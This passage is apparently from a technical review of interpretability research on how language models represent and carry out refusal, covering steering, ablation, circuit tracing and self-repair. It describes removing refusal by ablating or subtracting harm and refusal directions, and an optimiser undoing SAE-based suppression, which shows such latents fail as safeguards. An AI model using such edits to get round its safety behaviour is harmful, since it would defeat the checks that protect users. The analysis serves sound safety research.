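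They then multiplied the harm latents' activations by −3 and measured the refusal latents at the template tokens before the reply. As a control, they did the same with a random set of 100 times as many latents.

| Edit | Gemma: fall in refusal latents | Gemma: fall in probability of "I" | Llama: fall in refusal latents | Llama: fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm latents | 48% | 0.71 | 51% | 0.37 |
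| Random latents | 5% | 0.06 | 19% | 0.04 |

When Yeo and colleagues froze Llama's refusal latents at their original values, editing the harm latents did little to suppress refusal. This suggests that, in Llama, the harm latents affect the reply through the refusal latents (H → R → Y). Editing the harm latents had a larger effect in Gemma under the same conditions, so Gemma's harm latents may also affect the reply by another route.

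The evidence for the labels "harm" and "refusal" is weaker than the evidence for the steering effect. A latent that responds to every kind of harm would appear in all seven categories, so this method would label it a refusal latent. The "harm" latents might represent particular topics, such as drugs or violence, and the "refusal" latents might include a general harm signal. Steering both sets in a reply inversion task with neutral answers would help to test these possibilities.

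The edit is also stronger than removal. Multiplying by −3 gives a latent a negative activation, which it never has on ordinary inputs. Because both sets of latents point roughly along the refusal direction, the edit may lower the refusal latents directly. Suppose a harm latent has an activation of 5 and its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that a refusal latent's encoder measures. Multiplying by −3 moves the activation from 5 to −15, which shifts the refusal latent's input by −6 before any later layer runs. Random latents mostly lack this overlap, so the control doesn't account for it. A better control would use latents that are as close to the refusal direction as the harm latents but unrelated to harm.

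### Harm or broader moral content

"Harm" may be too narrow a label, since a model might refuse because of a wider moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with an interchange experiment on 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements in OLMo-3-7B. The experiment used a set of directions fitted to the difference between moral and neutral texts. It swapped values between paired requests along the top k directions and measured how far the readings along a refusal direction and a moral-judgement direction moved, as a fraction of the effect of an unrestricted swap.

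| Directions swapped (k) | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

In OLMo, swapping a single harm direction moved the refusal reading by 0.33, and adding more moral content did not increase the effect. About three quarters of what drove the refusal reading lay outside the moral directions. This suggests that refusal in OLMo depends on something close to harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, swapping the moral directions at layer 12 transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while swapping the harm direction alone transferred only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions transferred 0.54 and the harm direction 0.38, but 19 pairs were too few to decide between the explanations.

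An ablation supports the contrast between Llama and OLMo. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it at about 75%. In OLMo, the same ablation lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%. Calling Llama's direction "harm" would probably leave out part of what it represents.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges two weaknesses in the evidence from OLMo. The 95% interval for the overall gap between judgement and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so most of the evidence concerns readings inside the model rather than refusals.

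### Cones and independent directions

Refusal may also involve several variables. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal, and found sets of them that form cones. A polyhedral cone contains every combination

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ

whose weights λ are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. It is a concept cone for refusal if every direction in it controls refusal. In two dimensions, the cone built from (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.8, −0.6).

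The vectors that build a cone can be orthogonal and still depend on each other, because later layers can compute one reading from another. Suppose a state has the readings (a, b) and a later layer adds the first to the second, giving (a, a + b). Ablating the first direction changes the later state to (0, b), so the second reading changes too. The paper therefore introduces a stricter condition than orthogonality. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the state's alignment with the other unchanged across the layers. The researchers found several refusal directions that meet this condition and interpret them as distinct mechanisms, though they can't rule out that their search missed other regions.

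Finding a cone is limited evidence for several refusal mechanisms, because a single mechanism could also produce one. Suppose the later layers determine refusal from the activation's component along a single direction w. Adding any vector with a positive component along w would then raise refusal, and half of all directions have one. The ablation and independence conditions are harder to meet, but even two independent directions could feed the same decision. For example, harm and a missing fact could have separate directions that don't affect each other, while a late layer triggers refusal when the sum of the components along them is high. The model would then have only one refusal variable. A gradient search can also return the kind of illusory direction that Makelov and colleagues described.

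### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared directions for different reasons to decline, using 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concern safety or content policy, two ask for things the model can't do, two are incomplete or have no determinate answer, and one contains harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. For each set, they computed the direction as the difference in mean activation between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular.

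Steering made these differences hard to see. The test set had 100 harmless prompts and 100 that called for refusal, balanced so that each unsteered model refused half of each kind. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B gave similar results for most directions. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, with the directions mainly affecting how the model refuses. For example, a direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

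The refusal rates at full strength are weak evidence about mechanism, because the researchers chose strengths that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, and a model that refuses everything behaves the same way whatever the cause. Their results at lower strengths are more informative. The directions for non-safety categories took effect slightly more gradually, but refusals of harmless prompts still rose along with refusals of harmful ones. Random SAE latents had much weaker effects than the latents associated with refusal, so the size of the steering vector alone doesn't explain the similarity.

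Ablation did reveal differences. Removing the safety direction mostly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. The researchers also ablated each direction on a common pool of refused prompts, and compared the results with a mixed direction computed from all 11 sets:

| Direction ablated | Qwen: refusals removed | Llama: refusals removed | Gemma: refusals removed |
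|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals, unless the common pool contained few of them. The gap between single and mixed directions has a simple possible explanation, though. Suppose each direction is part shared and part specific:

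rᵢ = √ρ s + √(1 − ρ) uᵢ

Here s is the shared direction, and the specific directions uᵢ are perpendicular to s and to each other. All these vectors have length one, so the cosine between any two of the rᵢ is ρ. With ρ = 0.5, in the middle of the typical range, steering along any rᵢ with strength α raises the reading along s by 0.71α, so all 11 directions would induce refusal about equally well. Ablating rᵢ from a refusal of another kind removes only a fraction ρ of the shared signal, which here is half. In the average of the 11 directions, the specific parts largely cancel and the cosine with s is 0.96, so ablating the average leaves less than a tenth of the shared signal. One shared direction could explain why every direction works for steering but only the mixed one works well for ablation. It can't fully explain the results, because some of the measured cosines are close to zero.

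Joad and colleagues say they used these edits to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal "rather than to establish causal mediation". That caution is appropriate because a shared direction that controls refusal could represent the model's decision variable, a common part of refusal wording, or just some way in which all 11 sets of prompts differ from the harmless ones.

### Abstention for three reasons

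In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) matched their prompts more closely. They studied three reasons for declining: an ambiguous question, a question about something the model doesn't know, and a harmful request. Both prompts in a pair share a template. For example, "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" is paired with the same question about a nonexistent novel. They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B.

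Directions computed from matched pairs of prompts changed abstention more than directions computed from unrelated sets, probably because the matched directions contain less irrelevant content. Random vectors produced no clear trend. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between the unknown-fact and harm directions, 0.16 between ambiguity and unknown facts, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

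Steering with the unknown-fact or harm direction also changed abstention for the other two reasons. The ambiguity direction changed abstention on unknown facts but had no visible effect on harmful requests. In one example, the model had said it couldn't identify the actress in a fictional film role, but it invented one after the harm direction was subtracted. This would be surprising if the edit only removed harm.

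Shared structure could explain these cross-effects. A push of 16 along the harm direction, the size used in the main experiments, moves the unknown-fact reading by about 3. That could be enough to produce them, since Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects from some small pushes. The asymmetry is weaker evidence because the unsteered model refused every harmful request in the test, and those refusals may have been too far from the borderline for the ambiguity direction to reverse. A log-odds score would show whether the direction had any effect on them.

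### One shared variable, or several flattened by the push

These results are consistent with two broad explanations. The first is that harm, missing knowledge and other reasons all feed a single variable that determines whether the model declines, and each steering direction partly overlaps with that variable. The second is that the model keeps several separate variables, but steering strongly along any of them puts the later layers into the same general state of refusal.

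The success of the mixed direction suggests a shared component. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* also supports this. Itai and colleagues summarise it as finding that the two directions share a dominant component and diverge mainly in late layers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that ablating one direction lowered refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but that the states of over-refused prompts lay among those of prompts the model answered. Over-refusals may therefore arise differently from refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues' cosines of about 0.1 for one over-refusal direction also suggest this.

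*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* favours separate circuits for refusing harmful prompts and refusing questions about the model itself. At layer 20, ablating 250 harm-related latents lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 55% but left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the latents related to questions about the model lowered refusal of those questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful prompts. But separate detectors that feed one shared decision would produce the same pattern. At layer 31, ablating the harm latents also made the model comply more with questions about itself, as expected if the two routes had merged by then. Whether different steering vectors act through the same later components is a separate question.

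Not all the pushes in these experiments are extreme, which somewhat weakens the second reading. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 with a vector of length 100. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports a natural gap of 146 between harmful and ordinary prompts in the same model and layer, measured at the last token of the prompt. A push of 100 may therefore be within the natural range for the safety directions at that token. It could still be too large for the other categories, or for the later tokens, where Joad and colleagues applied it as the model wrote its reply.

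Interchange at natural values could distinguish the readings. The researcher would take a direction fitted only to harmful and harmless requests, and swap its value between different kinds of prompt. Assume that the direction captures the whole variable and that the model normally answers the ordinary question and declines the other two prompts:

| Base | Source of the value | One shared variable | Separate variables |
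|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Harmful request | declines | declines |
| Ordinary question | Question about an unknown fact | declines | answers |
| Question about an unknown fact | Ordinary question | answers | declines |
| Harmful request | Question about an unknown fact | declines | complies |

The swap in the top row most resembles a standard steering experiment, but only the other three swaps can distinguish between the two readings. If the variables are separate and strong steering reduces the differences, these three swaps should match the right-hand column at natural values, and refusals should spread to the other kinds of prompt only as the researcher increases the value beyond the natural range. A real direction will probably give intermediate results, so it would be better to report each row as a fraction of the natural contrast, as Che and Li do.

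The answer may also depend on where the researcher makes the swap. Separate detectors may feed one decision, as the clusters in Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggest for harm. If so, swaps at the last token of the instruction should match the column for separate variables, and swaps at the last token of the prompt should match the column for a shared variable.

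## How the edit reaches the output and whether refusal depends on it

If steering works by mechanism transfer, its effect should reach the output through the same later components that carry ordinary refusals. To test this, a researcher has to trace the steering effect through the later layers and then check whether ordinary refusals need the components it passes through.

### Patching between two runs of one prompt

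Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The interchange tests described so far are activation patching between runs with different prompts. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses the same prompt in both runs and steers only one, so every internal difference between the runs comes from the steering vector.

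They patched edges instead of whole states. An edge runs from the output of one component, such as an MLP, to the input of a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can change a single component's contribution to a single later input and leave everything else alone.

Suppose steering makes the model open its reply with "I" instead of "Here". The measure m is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here", where a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Say m is −4 without steering and 6 with it. If copying one edge's steered value into the unsteered run raises m to −3, that edge accounts for 1 of the 10 points of increase. Cheng and colleagues repeat this at every token of the reply where the two runs predict different next tokens. Testing every edge this way would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients and collect the highest-scoring edges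 into a circuit.

To test the circuit, they steer the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(unsteered)] / [m(steered) − m(unsteered)]

In the example, a circuit that brings m to 4.5 has a faithfulness of 0.85, the threshold they chose.

The researchers started with a difference-in-means refusal vector in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, adding it to make the models refuse harmless prompts and subtracting it to stop them refusing harmful ones. About 10% of the edges were enough to reach the 85% threshold (900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen). These totals include only edges from the steering layer onwards, since the steered and unsteered runs are identical before it. The edges outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect alone. The 85% may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers scored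 the edges and tested the circuits on the same prompts. They also kept only prompts on which steering had flipped the reply, so the circuits describe only successful steering.

### Three vectors, one circuit

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two more vectors at the same layer, one that makes the desired replies more likely and one that makes them more likely than undesired replies. The cosine similarities between the three kinds of vector were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90%, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. Random sets of edges of these sizes would overlap by about 15% at most. Steering with one vector through another vector's circuit kept most of the steering effect, while a random circuit of twice the size kept less than 10%.

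Two vectors can differ this much and still have the same effect if later components respond to only a small part of each. Some of the evidence supports this explanation. The researchers could set at least 85% of a vector's coordinates to zero without losing much of its effect, and the remaining coordinates overlapped across vectors more than chance would predict.

The three vectors are not fully independent. The researchers trained the two learned vectors on examples of the model complying with harmful requests, which they produced by steering it with the difference-in-means vector. The learned vectors were therefore trained partly to reproduce the first vector's output.

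Random circuits are also an easy baseline to beat. All vectors added at a given layer can affect the output only through the same later parts of the network, and a reply that opens with "I cannot" may use the same late components regardless of what caused the refusal. A better baseline would be the circuit for a vector with an unrelated effect, such as making the model reply in French. If that circuit overlapped with the refusal circuits by 80%, a 90% overlap between the circuits for different refusal vectors would be weak evidence of a route specific to refusal.

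### Attention patterns and attention values

An attention head has two separable parts. The query–key circuit compares the current token with each token up to that point and produces an attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to 1. The output–value circuit determines what the head copies from those tokens. Leaving out normalisation, the head's output at token t is

Σₛ aₜₛ hₛW

where aₜₛ is the weight on token s, hₛ is that token's state, and W is the output–value matrix.

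To see which part of the model steering uses, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering before generating each token, saved the attention patterns, and put them into the steered run. They did the same with the attention values, which the heads copy. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution, to the values in one and to the MLPs' inputs in the other. The table gives the fall in steering's success rate, in percentage points, over three models and two kinds of prompt.

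| Held at its unsteered value, or removed | Average loss | Range over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 8.8 | 3 to 15 |
| Attention values | 64.0 | 47 to 96 |
| Vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0 | 17 to 86 |
| Vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 | 23 to 76 |

Steering moved these rates by 79 to 99 points, so freezing the patterns removed about a tenth of its effect and freezing the values removed about seven tenths. The losses add up to more than the whole effect because the routes overlap. A head's output in one layer can reach an MLP in the next.

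A short calculation explains why the patterns matter so little. Steering adds the same vector αr to every token's state. If the pattern stays fixed, the head's output becomes

Σₛ aₜₛ(hₛ + αr)W = Σₛ aₜₛhₛW + αrW

The attention weights sum to 1, so the last term is the same whichever tokens the head reads from. Normalisation changes its size from token to token but not its direction. Cheng and colleagues compared these rW vectors with the model's output vocabulary. For one Gemma head, all three steering vectors gave words close in meaning to "forbidden". This result fits a refusal mechanism but can't distinguish harm from refusal.

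Ordinary refusals may depend much more on attention patterns than steered refusals do. In "Instructions to plant a bomb", the alarming word occupies one token, and attention heads have to carry information about it to the end of the prompt. Steering skips that step by adding its signal at every token. One could test this by running the bomb prompt with the attention patterns from "Instructions to plant a flower", from the steering layer onwards. If refusals fell by far more than 9 points, ordinary refusals would depend on something that steering mostly bypasses. If they hardly fell, the information had probably reached the end of the prompt before the steering layer, and ordinary and steered refusals could still share the same route.

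### Comparing the route with that of ordinary refusals

The circuits show how the effect of steering passes through a model. Cheng and colleagues compare steered circuits with each other, which can't establish that an unsteered model refuses by the same route. Their scoring method can also miss part of the ordinary refusal mechanism, because an edge that steering leaves unchanged has the same value in both runs and scores zero, even if every ordinary refusal depends on it.

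The missing comparison needs a second circuit, computed in the same model from unsteered runs on matched harmful and harmless prompts. It should cover the same layers and use the same measure. A high overlap between the two circuits would be encouraging, but the same edge can carry different signals, so the researcher would also have to test what the edges do:

| Test | If steering uses the ordinary route | If it uses another route |
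|---|---|---|
| Steer, with edges outside the ordinary circuit held at unsteered values | most of the effect remains | little of it remains |
| On a harmful prompt, give the steered circuit's edges their values from a harmless prompt | refusal falls | refusal mostly stays |
| Compare steered values on shared edges with those in natural refusals | similar values | different values |

The second test can fail for a different reason, since refusal may persist if another component carries the same information. The third test is needed because a vector could send the right components a signal they never receive on ordinary inputs.

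In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made a comparison like the third, but with word tasks instead of refusal. Their prompts gave ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. In a second version, they shuffled the answers among the examples, which hid the task. They then tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt by editing the last token's state.

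The reference edit replaced that state with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives the effects of the other edits as fractions of this edit's effect.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, at the length that works | 0.544 | 0.824 |

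In Shih and colleagues' experiments, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They steered the models without recreating the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one. However, Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was especially effective and edited only one token, so the natural task information could have been at other tokens. Refusal vectors can also work at much smaller sizes, since Arditi and colleagues induced refusal with an unscaled difference in means. Still, a study of refusal could easily make the same comparison, and a similar gap would be strong evidence against mechanism transfer at that site.

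They also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. When they subtracted it early, the task-specific effect vanished, so the vector hadn't quickly produced a task state that could last without it. The same test would suit the chain from harm to refusal. If steering sets a harm variable and a later layer computes the refusal decision from it, subtracting the vector after that layer should leave the refusal in place. If subtracting the vector removes the refusal no matter which later layer is used, later layers are probably responding to the vector itself.

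They also give an example of an edit that does change a variable the model uses. They fine-tuned language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one written token without changing the text. A Qwen model then applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly.

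A steering vector for the same task produced the intended next state in 64% of cases under the first set of rules. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that stores the state. Later layers could still have converted the vector into the right variable. We couldn't have told from the success rates alone how different the two edits were.

### Refusal circuits depend on training

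Nguyen and colleagues' swaps between harmful and harmless prompts show the ordinary side of the comparison. The circuits differed by model and by training method. In Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuning on example replies gave all the tested components similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47 on a scale where 1 means a swap fully changes the behaviour. So did preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. Fine-tuning on written safety reasoning produced a very uneven circuit, with one late MLP at −0.44, another at 0.25, and every attention head close to zero. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training.

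This is why both circuits have to come from the same chat model, and even then the ordinary circuit may be uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components was stable after reasoning training (a rank correlation of 0.93) but much less so after the other two methods (0.45 and 0.39). Such instability is expected when many components have nearly equal effects. A fair comparison would first compute the ordinary circuit twice, from separate halves of the prompts, because a steered circuit can't be expected to match the ordinary one better than the two halves match each other.

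Their steering results also suggest that the components most active in ordinary refusals aren't always the best places to steer. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, steering towards refusal lowered harmful replies to disguised requests by 18.8 points when applied at the layers where the harmful and harmless averages differed most, but by only 5.8 points at the layers where swaps had the largest effect, most of which come later. In Qwen fine-tuned on example replies, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues describe the first set of layers as recognising harm and the second as carrying out the refusal. Part of the difference could arise because states get longer in later layers, so the same steering strength is a smaller push relative to the state. A late edit also leaves fewer layers to act on it.

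### Where the refusal signal comes from

One can trace the route backwards from the refusal direction as well. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, asked which early SAE latents would change the reading along that direction. In Gemma 2 2B, they took the reading at layer 15, at the last token of the prompt, and computed its gradient with respect to the states at layer 5. Write gₜ for the gradient at token t and d for a latent's decoder direction. The sum

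Σₜ gₜ·d

estimates how much the refusal reading would rise if one added a unit of d at every token of the prompt. It is a straight-line estimate, so the researchers checked the top latents by steering with them.

One experiment used three prompts that the model answers but is close to refusing. For a prompt about a strategy for hugging someone, the highest-scoring latent was for sexual content. The high-scoring latents for a prompt about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium included ones for death and infectious disease, and those for a question about getting a client to pay included ones for scams and fakes. Steering with many of these latents made the model refuse, and the refusals mentioned the latent's topic. With the scam latent, for example, the model declined to explain how to scam people. Steering along the refusal direction itself produced refusals that were not slanted toward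 a latent's topic.

These results suggest a route from topic-specific concepts in early layers to a shared refusal signal in the middle layers. Yeo and colleagues found a similar order, in that lowering harm latents also lowered refusal latents later in the model. But the scam edit added "scam" to every token of the prompt, so the model may have refused because it treated the request as one about scams. In the causal model, the edit would then change X as well as H. A researcher could measure how much of the effect runs through the refusal direction by steering the scam latent while holding the reading along that direction at layer 15 at its unedited value. If the model still refused, the latent would have another route to the output.

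The wording of the refusals is weak evidence about how the model came to refuse because, as a reader of the post pointed out, a model may commit to refusing with its first few words and only then produce a reason. The gradient and the steering effects don't depend on that wording. Lee and colleagues call the study preliminary. They wrote the three prompts by hand, chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and steered with each latent's maximum activation or more, which may be far above its usual value on such prompts. They didn't study prompts that the model already refuses, which matter most for a claim about ordinary refusals, because they suspected that the refusal reading would be saturated there and the gradient uninformative.

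### Why refusal can survive a removal

Tracing a route doesn't show that refusal depends on it. The natural test is to remove something along the route and see whether refusals stop. If they do, and the removal caused no wider damage, that is good evidence that refusal depends on the route. If the removal has only a small effect, the result is much harder to interpret.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found an early example in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player was known for, and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer reduced the answer's score by less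 than the layer had directly contributed.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed the same behaviour for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define self-repair as the difference between the drop in the right token's logit expected from a component's direct contribution and the drop measured when the component is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the expected drop, so the model did better without the head.

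Some of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. With S and S′ for the scale of the stream before and after the removal,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shortens the stream by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half the expected loss of 0.5, even though no other component responds. Removing a safety feature could affect the logits of refusal words in the same way.

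Self-repair differs from plain redundancy, in which two components carry the same information all the time. For refusal, suppose that A is the feature under test and B is some other component:

| Arrangement | B's output when A is removed | Refusal without A | Refusal without B | Refusal without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active, and either is enough | unchanged | stays | stays | stops |
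| A active, B a dormant backup | rises | stays | stays | stops |
| B active, A unused | unchanged | stays | stops | stops |

Removing A alone gives the same result in all three cases, although the model uses A in the first two. Removing both A and B doesn't distinguish the cases either, because refusal stops every time. Measuring B's output after removing A, and the effect of removing B alone, is more informative. Downstream rescue also helps, because restoring A after an earlier edit has disabled both brings refusal back only if the model can use A. Che and Li's partial rescue of abstention in Llama is therefore some evidence that the model uses the direction they restored. Redundancy could also help explain why ablating a refusal direction everywhere has a much larger effect than removing it at one site.

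A researcher who suspects a backup can remove A while holding B at its original output. If refusals now fall, B had been compensating for the loss of A. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake, though. If A represents harm, it affects the reply through the later refusal decision, so freezing the components that make that decision would block A's effect. Counting refusals can also miss the effect of removing A. If the log-odds of refusal fall from 8 to 4, the model still refuses about 98% of the time.

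After Gemma was fine-tuned on example replies, steering one attention head barely changed its replies to harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for a change to one. That is possible, but they infer it from the finding that the model's components had similar effects on refusal. The result would be the same if the components were redundant, or if the steering was too weak to matter among so many components with similar effects. To show self-repair, they would need to record the other heads' outputs before and after the edit and find that they had changed to compensate.

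### Causal handles and complete bottlenecks

A successful removal can also be overinterpreted. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, distinguish a causal handle from a complete bottleneck. A set of latents is a causal handle if intervening on it changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck if, while the intervention remains in place, no small change elsewhere in the model's state can restore the behaviour. Many safety proposals need something close to a complete bottleneck, but an ordinary removal test supports only the claim that the latents are a causal handle.

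In one experiment, the behaviour was the classification made by a probe trained to detect a category of text. Setting selected latents to zero made the probe miss the category. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for a small change in the state that would restore the original classification while avoiding the directions that the suppressed latents respond to. The search succeeded in 74.9% of cases, averaged over categories, with only 0.2% of the suppressed latents active again.

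In another experiment, GPT-2 Small had to supply the correct name from two options, the same task Makelov and colleagues used. Suppressing selected latents made the model prefer the wrong name on 37 prompts, and the optimiser restored its preference for the correct name on all 37. Cui and colleagues found that refusal behaved similarly.

Suppressing these latents changed the result, so they had a causal effect, but the experiments show that they weren't complete bottlenecks. The experiments don't show that the model normally uses a second route. The optimiser could adjust hundreds of dimensions at once, and Makelov and colleagues' toy network shows that a search can find a path through parts of a network that are inactive on every ordinary input. One useful control would be to run the same search, with the same limit on the size of the change, for an answer the model had never favoured. If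 the search succeeded just as often, the 37 recoveries would mostly reflect the power of the optimiser.

A model may also still use a feature that fails this test. It could rely on a harm latent for every refusal it gives, even if some other change to its state would produce the same reply. If refusals survive the latent's removal without any optimisation, that is better evidence that the model naturally has a second route to refusal. The recoveries still matter to anyone who plans to use the latent as a safeguard, because they show that controlling it doesn't guarantee control of the behaviour. How much they matter depends on whether real inputs can push the model into similar states, which an optimised change to the state can't show.
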